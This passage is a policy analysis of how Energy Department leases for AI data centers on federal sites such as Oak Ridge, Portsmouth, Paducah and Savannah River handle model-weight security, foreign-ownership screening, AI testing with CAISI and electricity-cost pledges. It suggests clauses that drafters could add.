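| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data | Controls for servers and networks, as Biden planned in section 4(i) |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, Level 3 | Defense contractors that face state-backed hackers | A certificate the landlord can ask to see |
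| NIST SP 800-171 | Sensitive unclassified government information | A more basic set of controls |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | Access to sensitive data | Strict limits on which staff and programs can reach the weights |
| NIST Secure Software Development Framework, with its AI supplement | Flaws in software, including AI models | A duty for whoever develops the model |
| FIPS 140-3 | Hardware that processes and protects sensitive data | Encryption equipment |

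Agencies wrote several of these standards to protect government information. A private company's model weights aren't government information, so a lease that only cites such a standard by name may not require the lessee to protect them. The lease has to state that the lessee will protect the weights as if the standard applied to them.

IFP considered the list a useful baseline but not enough against the most sophisticated attackers. It also wanted background checks on staff, test attacks by government hackers and a study of what FIPS 140-3 misses in AI hardware. A company needs the government to clear its employees and an intelligence agency to run the test attacks, so a serious security clause would also commit the department to help.

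A drafter can describe how much security is enough by using the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organization RAND. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading state hacking services, and level 5 those services' highest-priority operations. IFP cited the report's finding that stopping sophisticated attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make.

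The RAND levels are useful for setting a goal, such as "level 4 within two years of opening". They are harder to enforce, because nobody can prove that a site would defeat a foreign spy service, and the detailed measures date from 2024. A lease could set the level as the goal and the certifiable standards as the minimum, with regular test attacks to measure the gap between them.

A better standard may come from the government. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised technical standards for high-security AI data centers and assigned the work to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. Because the standards are intended for military and intelligence users, they may be stricter than a commercial tenant would accept. Until they exist, a lease can require the lessee to adopt them within a fixed time after publication.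 The lessee will probably ask for a cap on the cost, since it would be agreeing to rules that haven't been written yet.

CAISI is the natural body to name for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. He took "safety" out of the name and made the center the industry's main government contact for testing AI. The evaluations continued, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release.

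Five major developers had already agreed to much of what Biden's testing term would have required, without getting any land for it. These agreements are with the developers themselves, which avoids the problem of a landlord that doesn't control the model, but they are voluntary. A lease could require any company that trains frontier models at the site to keep an agreement with CAISI "or its successor" in force, and to extend it to models it uses only internally. The requirement to keep an agreement would change little for those five companies, except that they would lose the freedom to withdraw. It would matter most for a developer that has no agreement.

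## What the Energy Department asked of bidders in 2025

The Department of Energy issued four solicitations in the autumn of 2025, one for each site it had chosen in July. It offered bare land and no money, so each winner would have to pay to build, run and remove its project. The documents vary in name and detail because different offices ran the competitions.

| Site | Issued in 2025 | Deadline | Land on offer | Projects allowed |
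|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 8 | November 7, 2025, then rolling | About 44,000 acres | Integrated, phased or energy only |
| Oak Ridge | September 30 | December 1, 2025 | About 245 acres in two areas | Integrated, phased or, in the larger area, energy only |
| Savannah River | September 30 | December 5, 2025, later January 9, 2026 | 3,103 acres in ten tracts, with 250 to 450 acres likely to be leased | Integrated, phased or energy only |
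| Paducah | October 31 | January 30, 2026 | About 785 acres | Integrated, phased or energy only |

Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* identifies the same three project types at all four sites. An integrated project combines a data center with its own power supply. A phased project opens the data center first, usually on grid power, and adds generation later. An energy project builds only power plants, storage or transmission.

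Published figures for the amount of land in Idaho differ. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), gives about 44,000 acres. *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' account of the department's information day for bidders, gives up to 100,000. Perkins Coie describes the 44,000 acres as prioritized for rapid deployment, so the larger figure probably covers all the land the laboratory was willing to consider. Bidders should rely on the department's figure.

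NNSA (2025) first set a December 5 deadline for Savannah River, but SamSearch's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a copy of the procurement notice, shows January 9. The Department of Energy announced the Paducah solicitation in *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) on November 4, four days after the date Perkins Coie gives for the solicitation.

These deadlines ruled out starting construction by the end of 2025, the target in the department's April request for information. According to Holland & Knight's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, the department expected to choose its Idaho winners on December 19. At Oak Ridge, it wanted to finish negotiating within 90 days of the deadline, or by March 1, 2026.

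### Who may bid

Version 1.1 of the Oak Ridge solicitation, which the Department of Energy released on October 14, 2025, contains much wording that drafters could reuse. Bidders had to be companies organized under US law, majority-owned and controlled by Americans, with business premises in the country. The department would not review offers from foreign persons or organizations.

Under the ownership rule, a company could bid even if a foreign government's investment fund owned 49% of its shares, as long as Americans controlled the company. The department relies on a separate review, described below, to catch risky cases.

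The department invited data center operators, energy companies and consortia to bid and did not require them to develop AI, so the lessee might never have trained a model. It asked each team to name the member responsible for financing, building and operating the project. Someone drafting the lease can use that answer to see which company can carry out duties on physical and network security, but the answer may not identify any company that controls a model.

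The department also barred "entities of concern", a term from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The term covers organizations on any of four federal lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations, and a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It also covers anyone the Secretary of Energy identifies, in coordination with his intelligence office, as posing an unmanageable threat to national security or a threat of theft of American intellectual property. The Secretary can therefore act without waiting for another agency to update its list.

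By law, the ban mainly concerns the department's own money, such as grants and loans of $10 million or more, so it probably doesn't cover a tenant that only pays rent. To cover tenants, the department required bidders to certify that neither they nor any project participant was an entity of concern, and it proposed a lease clause that would keep such entities out of the project. A tenant that signed the lease would be bound by that clause even if the statute didn't apply to it. A lease can also bind a tenant to a cybersecurity standard that agencies wrote for government contractors.

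The certification also has a gap, because the department did not define "project participant". It uses "team member" for organizations that join the bidder to carry out part of the project, a description that poorly fits a customer that later rents computers over the internet. A blacklisted company could therefore argue that renting computing power at the site does not breach the clause, although export controls might still stop it. The clause should name such customers if the aim is to exclude them.

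### Foreign ties before and after signing

Each bidder at Oak Ridge had to disclose its foreign connections and those of every participant. The department exempted national laboratories and domestic government bodies, and let universities answer fewer questions. Bidders had to update their disclosures within 15 business days of learning of a change in circumstances, a duty that continues for the life of the lease.

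In a "research, technology and economic security" review, officials use the disclosures to check for undue foreign influence. This review is separate from the review of technical merit, and officials can share the findings with other agencies. If they see a risk, they can require the bidder to reduce it, for instance by removing a person or company from the project. If a significant risk remains, the department can reject the bidder or, if the lease is already signed, terminate it.

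The department does not allow appeals of the review. That probably wouldn't prevent every lawsuit, but courts usually defer to agencies on national security. Lenders have reason to worry, because the department set no deadline for its decisions and did not say what counts as a significant risk. A bidder could reasonably ask for time to replace an unacceptable investor before the department ends the lease.

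This part of the solicitation sets an ownership threshold and a schedule for updates, both missing from the investor term in Biden's January 2025 order. But that term also covered who financed the AI models running in the data center. At Oak Ridge, the department asked about a model developer's investors only if the developer was on the project team.

Appendix C of the solicitation contains clauses that the department might require in the final lease. Under one of them, the tenant would have to give advance notice of nine kinds of events involving itself, its partners or the project. Most concern ownership and money, such as a new investor, lender or parent company from a "foreign country of concern". The solicitation does not define that phrase, so a lease should borrow a definition from a statute. The CHIPS and Science Act, for example, names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

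Two of the nine events are closely related to AI security. The first is a technology license or transfer of intellectual property to a country of concern, if the technology is in the same area as the project. If an AI developer were a project partner, licensing its model weights to a Chinese company would count. The second is a change in equipment. The tenant would have to report new internet-connected equipment from a country of concern, equipment with source code written there, or any entity from there with physical or remote access to the equipment after delivery, such as a Chinese firm hired to maintain the servers remotely.

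Both duties require only notice. The department would then have to decide whether the change increased the risk and how the tenant should respond. The clause could help officials stop a bad deal, but it offers little protection against theft because the tenant wouldn't know about a theft in advance.

### The Security Plan

The main security term at Oak Ridge, Section 4.4.2(f), required every bidder to propose a Security Plan to reduce "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks associated with the Project." The Department of Energy expected to refine the plan with the winning company. The final version would reflect the company's plans and the site's needs, "based on existing standards".

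The department would then review and monitor security throughout the lease. If it identified a new risk, it could require further measures, including changes to the plan. If the risk was significant and the tenant could not reduce it enough, the department could terminate the lease.

Such a plan could protect model weights very well. Weight theft is a cyber risk associated with an AI data center, and nothing in the section prevents the department from requiring strong controls. The power to amend the plan also matters, because attackers' methods will change during a lease of ten years or more.

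But a bidder could read the section much more narrowly, because the department named no standard, attacker or asset to protect. A company could offer ordinary commercial data center security and argue that this was an existing standard. It could also treat the "security needs of the site" as protection for the national laboratory next door, and say little about protecting the computers on its own plot. The laboratory's needs may add few requirements, since the department reported no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions on either area it was offering.

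A drafter could settle these doubts by adding two sentences. One would list model weights, including those that belong to customers, among the things the plan must protect. The other would name the minimum standard and the date by which the tenant must meet it. The lease should also require the tenant to follow the final plan, because a plan submitted with a bid may not be binding.

Bidders had another reason to keep their plans vague. The department warned them that the Freedom of Information Act applied to their proposals, and advised them to leave out "any critically sensitive proprietary detail". They could mark passages as confidential, but the department would make the final decision on release, and they had to submit everything by e-mail. A careful company would not describe the defenses of its most valuable models under those conditions, so officials would have had to choose a winner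 without seeing the most important security details. The department could instead ask every bidder for a short summary and only the finalists for a detailed annex, sent through a secure channel.

### The other possible clauses

Appendix C contains seven other clauses. Three deal with wages, labor disputes and eligibility for government contracts. The others cover kickbacks, interference with the department's work, restoration of the land, and wildlife and cultural resources. The department reserved the right to choose which ones to use after negotiating the project's terms.

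The environmental clauses show that the department can write detailed duties. Before building, the tenant would have to map vegetation, assess wildlife and record soil and water conditions. After the lease ended, it would have to restore the site, using a reference plot as the standard, with monitoring that typically lasts more than five years. An inspector could check each step. A drafter could write the security duties the same way, requiring a survey of the defenses before the first training run and regular tests against that baseline.

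The kickback clause is the only one with general flow-down wording. It would require the tenant to put most of the clause into all its subcontracts, and to make subcontractors pass it on. The clause defines a subcontract as an agreement to obtain supplies, materials, equipment or services, so it covers companies that sell to the tenant but not those that buy computing power from it. A security clause with the same wording would bind the firm that installs the cameras, but not an AI developer that rents the servers.

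The clause on interference could require the tenant to make reasonable changes to accommodate the department's new programs. The clause is meant to stop the tenant from interfering with the department's operations, so an official who used it to bring in a model testing program would go beyond its purpose.

### How security affects a bidder's ranking

The Department of Energy planned to rank Oak Ridge proposals on five factors. The two most important were the return to the government, meaning rent or other payment, and the bidder's financial capability, which together outweighed the other three. The team's organization, experience and past performance ranked third. The project description and the project plan, which includes the Security Plan, tied for last.

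The department gave no percentages, but its ranking of the factors implies an upper limit on the project plan's weight. If the factors shared 100 points, rent and finance would get more than 50, leaving fewer than 50 for the other three. The project plan ties for last among those three, so it could get at most about 16. It has 17 headings, including security, water, workforce and construction. If all the headings counted equally, the Security Plan would be worth less than one point.

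This arithmetic is only illustrative, because officials would make an overall judgment of each proposal and didn't have to treat the headings equally. Under the experience factor, they would also judge whether a bidder understood and would comply with the security requirements for developing on the site. They could exclude any bidder whose proposal posed an unacceptable risk on any factor. Bidders could therefore lose the competition because of a very poor Security Plan, but they would gain little from an excellent one.

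A sensible bidder would plan for adequate security and put any extra money into rent or stronger financing. A company that budgeted for defenses against foreign intelligence services, and offered less rent as a result, would risk losing to one that skipped those defenses and offered more. The Institute for Progress had described the same disadvantage in the wider AI market.

The ranking makes sense if the department mainly feared an unfinished building, since a bidder that can't raise the money will never have model weights to protect. The department also planned to improve the winner's Security Plan later, so it may have seen little reason to score the first draft heavily. But bidders had to offer their best terms at the start, so a tenant that had already promised a high rent would resist an expensive security duty it hadn't budgeted for.

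The department can avoid this by publishing a minimum security standard with the solicitation. Every bidder would then have to pay to meet it, and the department could still choose the winner by rent. Biden's order would not have solved the problem either, because it did not weight its criteria.

Officials could also consider four policy goals when choosing among proposals: building data centers together with power plants, spreading projects geographically, using domestic suppliers, and giving the site access to computing and power. None of these goals rewards a company for protecting its models or letting outsiders test them.

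### What remained of the January 2025 terms

This table compares the AI terms of Biden's order with the Oak Ridge solicitation. Some terms appear in more than one column because the department kept only part of each.

| January 2025 term | Kept | Weakened | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of investors | Disclosure, continuing review and power to exclude a participant | Covers a model's backers only if its developer is on the project team | |
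| Security proposal from each bidder | Security Plan | | |
| Standards to protect the site and model weights | | "Existing standards", with none named | Any mention of model weights |
| Rules for computing hardware | | Supply chain risk in the Security Plan; possible notice of some foreign equipment | FedRAMP High, annual review of the rules and penalties set by regulation |
| Description of planned frontier training | | Description of who will use the data center and how | Any question about frontier models |
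| Evaluations with the AI Safety Institute | | | The whole term |
| Joint assessment of models' national security implications | | | The whole term |
| Government access to models | | Option to offer computing power to the department | Any commitment to provide models |
| Plans to share spare computing with small firms | | | The whole term |
| American-made chips | | Possible credit for using domestic suppliers | Any required share or plan to qualify chips |

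The department kept most of the protection against foreign investors but much less of the protection for models. The Oak Ridge solicitation never mentions CAISI or its earlier name. It uses "evaluation" to refer to judging proposals and environmental effects, and "Frontier" only as the name of the laboratory's supercomputer.

"Government access" could mean several things. Officials could enter the leased land, which would help them inspect physical security. Bidders could also offer computing power to the department or its researchers, possibly as part of the rent. Neither would give the government access to the models that a tenant or its customers train at the site.

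In the solicitation, the department prohibited any use of the property that "adversely affects the adequate protection of the health and safety" of workers, the community or the government. This clause probably does not ban training a model that could help make a biological weapon, because the surrounding provisions concern construction, fences and compatibility with the site. Even if it did, it would not require anyone to test a model to find out whether it was dangerous.

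The question about customers is the most useful starting point for a testing duty. Section 4.4.2(l) required bidders to describe how the data center would be used, by whom, and for how long compared with its expected lifetime. The department might learn from the answer that an AI developer had reserved the whole building. It could also ask whether any customer planned to train frontier models there and, if so, require a testing agreement with CAISI. It would need to ask again during the lease, since customers can change.

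### Idaho, Savannah River and Paducah

The three other competitions largely resembled the one at Oak Ridge. Holland & Knight reports that in Idaho the department wanted "secure, scalable" computing infrastructure and, as at Oak Ridge, let applicants offer computing resources. The department also promised favorable consideration to projects that combined new AI infrastructure with new nuclear power.

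Idaho bidders had to arrange more for themselves. Hogan Lovells reports that the department would not share its internal power network, federal water rights or a fiber connection. Applicants would have to buy enough Idaho water rights on the open market.

The department also kept revising the Idaho solicitation. Perkins Coie cites a seventh amendment dated November 5, two days before the first deadline. Because the department accepted later applications on a rolling basis, it could have added a model security requirement for those applicants without starting a new competition. Late changes can be unfair to companies that have already prepared bids, so the first deadline would have been a natural time to add the requirement.

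Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a set of machine-written summaries on a contract-tracking site, describes the same requirements at Savannah River for US organization, majority domestic ownership and foreign-influence review, along with lease terms of up to 50 years. The NNSA would not consider a proposal without power generation, but data center and energy groups could apply separately if they showed a clear link between their projects.

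Under the rules described in the Savannah River summaries, anyone entering the site would also need a badge and have to follow access procedures, but staff working inside the tenant's facilities would not need security clearances. The badges help protect a working weapons site from visitors. Without a clearance requirement, the tenant would decide how thoroughly to vet the people who handle its servers, unless the lease set a standard. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle attended the information day on December 9, which shows that companies that train models were interested in the site, though not that they bid.

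At Paducah, the tenant would need the department's written consent before transferring rights to a "foreign-influenced entity", according to Sweetspot's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. This adds some protection if the tenant later tries to sell its interest to a buyer that could not have passed the original review.

None of the three law firms' summaries mentions a duty to protect model weights or test models at any site. This is modest evidence that the other solicitations didn't contain one, because the firms were advising developers on whether to bid and such an unusual obligation would have been worth a warning.

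The department had a strong legal basis for adding a clause on model weights at Paducah. The Department of Energy's *CX-270971* (2026), an environmental notice from May, states that the department intended to lease the 785 acres under the Hall Amendment. The amendment's national security wording would have supported such a clause, which the department could still have added when it negotiated the lease.

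## Who was chosen at each Energy Department site

By early December 2026, the government had announced data center developers for two of the four sites it opened to competition in 2025. The Department of Energy chose Brookfield for Paducah, and the NNSA chose Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. The department turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge, at least for now, and appears not to have announced a winner in Idaho. The largest project is at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was not one of the four sites. It is also the only project where a company that trains AI models, OpenAI, has publicly agreed to use the computers.

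| Site | Developer and its trade | Known user | Size | Power source | Published cost | Federal land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy, the energy arm of Japan's SoftBank | OpenAI | 10 GW, partly on private land | Existing grid at first, then mostly new gas plants | $33.3 billion for gas plants, $4.2 billion for power lines | An affiliate had leased 189 acres by April 2026 |
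| Paducah | Brookfield, an investment firm; NextEra, a power company | None named | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | More than $100 billion | About 785 acres; lease apparently unfinished in late August 2026 |
| Savannah River | Amentum, an engineering contractor | None named | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, gas and later nuclear | None | In negotiation since July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | None | None | None | None | None | Proposals declined for now |
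| Idaho | None announced | None | None | None | None | No lease announced |
| Los Alamos and Sandia | None known | None | None | None | None | Status unclear |

No announcement for any site mentions a duty to protect model weights or test AI models. The leases may contain such a duty, but none of them appears to be public.

### Portsmouth

The department's first step at Portsmouth was a November 2025 proposal to lease 189 acres of the closed uranium plant there, according to the Department of Energy's *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025). It cited the Hall Amendment, which lets the Secretary of Energy set lease terms to promote national security. By late April 2026, Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC had leased the land for an AI and cloud computing campus, according to the department's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026). This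 appears to be the only signed lease the department has clearly confirmed at any of the sites.

The lease is phased. In the first phase, the tenant studies whether the campus is feasible and what permits and design it needs. The tenant must also substantially complete an environmental assessment of the land. The department could use the phases for security too, by requiring an approved security design before the tenant may start building. This would be easier to enforce than a later threat to end the lease, because the tenant would have spent relatively little before construction.

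On March 20, 2026, the department announced plans for SB Energy to develop a 10-gigawatt data center campus at the site, with 10 gigawatts of new power generation. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), the plan includes 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants, for which Japan is providing $33.3 billion under a trade agreement with the United States. SB Energy is investing $4.2 billion in transmission lines with the utility AEP Ohio. The department gave no cost for the data centers.

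In a fact sheet of the same date, the Department of Energy (2026) described its tenant as an "SB Energy-affiliated entity." This is presumably Pike County Portsmouth DC, but the department did not name the company or its owners. Baxtel, a data center information site, mentions January reports that another company, New Day Data Centers, proposed to build at the plant. Anyone reviewing the lease should establish who owns the tenant. SoftBank is Japanese, so SB Energy would probably have failed Oak Ridge's requirement that bidders be majority American-owned.

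OpenAI joined the project in August, agreeing to take about 8 gigawatts of "IT" capacity (OpenAI, 2026). That term normally means the power for the computers alone. With cooling and other equipment added, OpenAI's share could be nearly all of a 10-gigawatt campus. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI will pay for each part only once it becomes available.

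As part of the deal, Nvidia, which makes the AI chips, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity. That support covers "land, power and shell", the industry's term for a building with electricity but no computers in it. Exchange Monitor's *Nvidia reaches agreement for DOE Portsmouth data site* says Nvidia reached a lease agreement for this capacity, with OpenAI as the tenant. Anyone working out who owes what at Portsmouth would therefore need to see Nvidia's contract as well as the federal lease and OpenAI's lease.

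OpenAI said it was contracting for the capacity partly to do "frontier training," so it may train some of its most capable models on this campus. Biden's January 2025 order was meant to protect and test such models, but the federal lease may not cover the buildings where OpenAI would train them.

Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that SB Energy had applied for permits to build on a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the plant. The applications cover multiple data centers and power plants, and SB Energy holds options to buy the land. It was unclear whether OpenAI's first data centers would be on federal land. OpenAI says the project will use both private land and land the department controls.

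If the lease applies its security duties only to the leased land, SB Energy could satisfy them while OpenAI trains its models on the private part of the campus. To cover that training, the department would need to define the project as the whole campus. It could ask for this in exchange for something the private part needs, such as use of the plant's existing water system, which OpenAI says the project is working with the department to arrange.

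The length of OpenAI's lease also gives the department a way to enforce security duties. Any OpenAI building on the federal land would need a renewal under the Hall Amendment to last the full 20 years, and the department could refuse it if the tenant had neglected those duties.

The power supply may give the government another way to impose security terms. Baxtel reports that the US government will own the campus's gas plant. If so, the government would have a say in the campus's power as well as its land, and could put those terms in a power contract. In its own announcements, the department describes SB Energy as building the generation but doesn't say who will own it, so a drafter would have to confirm the ownership first.

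### Paducah

The Department of Energy announced the Paducah project on July 29, 2026, about six months after the deadline for offers. It split the work between Brookfield, which will develop and operate the data center campus, and NextEra Energy, which will build and own the power plant and batteries. ABC News describes Brookfield as an investment firm with more than $1 trillion in assets, including real estate, energy and data center services. Two electric cooperatives, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase, will supply the campus with electricity.

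Neither Brookfield nor the department has named the companies that will use the computers. The campus is for "artificial intelligence and high-performance computing", which could mean training new models, running existing ones or doing scientific calculations. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) puts the campus's computing capacity at about 1.2 of its 1.8 gigawatts. The rest is presumably for cooling and other equipment.

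Because two companies are involved, the department has to decide which one is responsible for each security duty. Brookfield will control the building, so it is the natural choice to guard the servers. But an attacker could also shut down the data center by disabling NextEra's plant, so the lease or a separate agreement should cover the plant too and require the two companies to report attacks to each other.

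The Paducah lease had probably not been signed when the project was announced. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026), published on August 4, describes the campus as standing on about 785 acres of "leased land". About three weeks later, Pounds reported a department spokesman as saying that the department was still working to complete and sign leases at Paducah and Portsmouth. The spokesman's account is more reliable because he was describing what remained to be done, while the newsletter was celebrating the project. At Portsmouth he may have meant further parcels, since the department called the first 189 acres "Batch 1".

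The government may be giving the Paducah project more than land. In the department's announcement, Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky thanked the Energy Secretary for "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project." Neither explained the commitment. If it includes a loan or a guarantee, the department could attach security terms to that support as well.

### Savannah River

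The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Amentum for Savannah River on July 20, 2026, with the terms still to be negotiated. In *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026), the agency wrote that selection for negotiations "does not constitute a final lease award." It planned a phased lease, as at Portsmouth, for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors. The agency published no cost, completion date or acreage.

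Amentum is a government engineering contractor, so others will probably supply much of the data center expertise. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) names DC BLOX, a digital infrastructure provider, as a partner. DC BLOX and Google helped found a coalition that promotes nuclear power in South Carolina, and Google sent people to the NNSA's information day in December 2025. These ties are weak evidence that Google might rent the computers. Neither the NNSA nor Amentum has named a user.

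The NNSA also made any agreement subject to "safety and security evaluations." This is the closest thing to a published security condition at any of the sites, but the agency did not say what the evaluations would cover. Savannah River is a working weapons site, so the evaluators will probably check whether the data center endangers the weapons work or lets outsiders near it. They could approve the project without considering whether someone might steal an AI model from the data center.

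A drafter could widen the evaluation by giving evaluators a list of things to check in the data center itself, such as who can reach the servers and how the operator would detect a theft. Amentum hasn't yet signed a lease that fixes its costs, so asking now is cheaper than asking after it signs.

### The sites without a developer

The department received proposals for Oak Ridge before the December 1, 2025 deadline but decided not to pursue them for the time being. Ben Williams, a spokesman for its cleanup office there, told Pounds that the department would concentrate on the leases in Ohio and Kentucky, and gave no further reason. He said it had not yet decided on future missions for Oak Ridge or whether they would include large data centers.

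Size may be part of the explanation. The Oak Ridge offer was 245 acres, 83 of which belong to a national historical park, and the Paducah offer was more than three times as large. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the first lease at Portsmouth was smaller than the Oak Ridge offer.

If the department reopens the Oak Ridge competition with a minimum security standard, the earlier bidders may hesitate to bid again, because they spent time and money on proposals that led nowhere.

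In Idaho, the department appears not to have announced any developers, almost a year after December 19, 2025, the selection date that Exchange Monitor reported. It may still be reviewing applications that arrived after the first deadline. Bidders also had to arrange their own water and power, which made a quick start harder.

The department left Los Alamos and Sandia, the two nuclear weapons laboratories in New Mexico, out of its first four competitions, and no private developer for either is publicly known. Sandia had little land to offer a large project, and Los Alamos had little electric power.

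### Behind the schedule of April 2025

No site met the target the Department of Energy set in April 2025 for starting construction, and no published plan would meet its target for starting operation.

| Site | Start of construction | First or full operation |
|---|---|---|
| Target of April 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
| Portsmouth | Planned for October 2026, at least on private land | First 800 MW in 2028, full campus in 2032 |
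| Paducah | No date published | Full campus in 2031 or 2032 |
| Savannah River | No date published | No date published |

Portsmouth came closest to meeting the first target, if a groundbreaking ceremony counts. Officials held one there on March 20, 2026, less than three months late. Exchange Monitor's *Webcast available of Ports Technology Campus ceremony* quotes Tim Walsh, the department's head of environmental cleanup, as saying the project should be complete within two years. But five weeks after the ceremony, the tenant of the 189 acres was still studying whether the land was suitable. By August, SB Energy was planning to start building in October. In mid-November, Pike County still said it expected construction to begin in 2026.

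The expected length of the work has also grown. In its March 20 fact sheet, the department predicted four years of construction jobs, twice Walsh's estimate. In August, OpenAI gave a figure of six years.

Much of the delay in finishing comes from getting enough electricity. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 because that power can largely use AEP's existing equipment. Everything after that needs new gas plants and transmission lines. Those first 800 megawatts are less than a sixth of what Anthropic expected a single training run to need that year, so a modern AI campus almost immediately needs more power than an old nuclear site's grid connection can supply.

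The department also issued its solicitations too late to meet the first target, and then took about six months after the deadlines to name developers for Paducah and Savannah River. It has not published reasons for the delay, though a phased lease on contaminated land with a new power plant is complicated to negotiate.

Some projects still face state review and old contamination. As of July, the Kentucky Public Service Commission had not yet approved the Paducah power agreement. The department estimates that cleanup at Paducah will cost about $17 billion, and the tenant at Portsmouth has to assess the land before designing anything. OpenAI warned that its project also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

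The slow start weakens the argument that security terms would delay construction. At Savannah River, officials could agree on a security standard while the developer waits for power from gas turbines and, later, reactors. They have less time at Portsmouth, where SB Energy wants the first buildings ready in 2028.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The condition officials mention most often at all three projects is about electricity bills. President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a promise that data centers will not push the cost of their power onto other customers. US technology companies signed it, according to EnergyTech's *DOE Partners with Softbank and AEP Ohio*. In July 2026 the White House added several utilities, including NextEra, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase, and most Republican governors, Tamborrino reported.

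It is unclear whether SB Energy, Brookfield or Amentum signed the pledge. The department describes the Portsmouth project as complying with the pledge and the other two as consistent with it, but a project can meet those descriptions without its developer having promised anything.

In its Portsmouth fact sheet, the department set out what the pledge requires and how SB Energy would meet each part:

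- Build, bring or buy new power. SB Energy will build gas plants.
- Pay for power lines. It will invest $4.2 billion with AEP Ohio.
- Pay whether or not the data center uses the power. SB Energy and AEP will agree on a special rate for the campus, so that the project pays for new plants and lines even if it needs less electricity than planned.
- Create local jobs and train workers.
- Help the grid in emergencies, by using less electricity for a time or by supplying backup power.

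Tamborrino calls the pledge "nonbinding," so a household whose bill went up probably couldn't sue a signatory for breaking it. Other documents can make some of the promises binding. Once AEP has a special rate in force, SB Energy has to pay it like any other customer. In Kentucky, the state commission can reject the power agreement or ask for changes before approving it. The department could also copy the pledge's promises into a lease and treat breaking them as a breach of the lease.

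A company that keeps all its promises might still raise other people's electricity bills. Before the new plants start running, the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth will come mainly from the existing grid. A customer that large can push up the regional price of electricity even if it pays for all the power lines it needs.

The promised power surplus is also smaller than it sounds. At Paducah, the gas plants would produce just 0.2 gigawatts more than the campus can use. The department says that generation and storage together will exceed the campus's needs, but batteries only store electricity. At Portsmouth, the planned generation and the planned data centers are both 10 gigawatts, so there would be spare power only when some of the computers were idle or not yet built. Savannah River would have a larger surplus, with 2 gigawatts planned for a 1-gigawatt data center, unless the reactors replace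 the gas plants instead of adding to them.

The department's list of commitments contains nothing about AI models, but it shows that the administration is willing to announce public conditions for data centers and check named projects against them. Officials could create a similar pledge on model security quickly, without new legislation. Like the existing commitments, it would not be binding until it was written into a lease or contract.

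### Local objections and Pike County's terms

Forster reports growing opposition to data centers in Ohio, mainly over electricity bills and water. The department has answered the concern about bills with the pledge. OpenAI says the Portsmouth buildings will recirculate their cooling water and, once the cooling system is filled, use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. It will publish the expected amount only after the site design is final, so residents can't yet check the claim. OpenAI has promised annual reports on water, energy and local hiring, and has matched SB Energy's $40 million for community projects.

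Contamination is also a worry at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant. The department says SB Energy has agreed to pay for faster cleanup there, but its fact sheet gives no amount or deadline. Local politicians have been more welcoming. In SB Energy's August announcement, Pike County Commissioner Tony Montgomery said he hoped the project would help young people stay in the area.

The two Tennessee counties around Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane, are imposing two-year moratoriums on data centers, and a regional environmental group, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, wants an 18-month national pause. The county moratoriums don't apply inside the city of Oak Ridge, Pounds notes, and the department did not cite local opposition when it turned down the proposals.

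Pike County (2026) has published the most specific public terms for any of these projects. On November 18, 2026, it released the terms it wants from SB Energy and invited public comment before it signs anything. SB Energy would pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion over 15 years in place of property taxes if it builds all 17 planned data center buildings. Of that, $120 million would be due by September 2029, whether or not any building was running. A further $300 million would follow in three installments, tied to the financing of the first, third and fifth buildings, if a new port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax.

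These terms are much easier to enforce than the pledge because each sets an amount and a date or triggering event. A federal security duty could work the same way, with a first test attack due before the first building opens and another whenever the campus adds a set number of buildings. The county also wants SB Energy to cover up to $6 million of the county's documented costs from the project. The department could ask for a similar fund for security inspections, within the legal limits on how the department may spend a tenant's money.

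Pike County's draft agreement covers several thousand acres "at and around" the campus, so it would apply to buildings on either side of the federal boundary. It also defines "the Company" to include SB Energy's tenants and operators, but OpenAI would have to accept the agreement before the county could hold it to any of the terms. If OpenAI accepted, it would have published obligations to Pike County, while no public document shows that it has any to the Department of Energy.

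## Leases on military bases and Interior Department land

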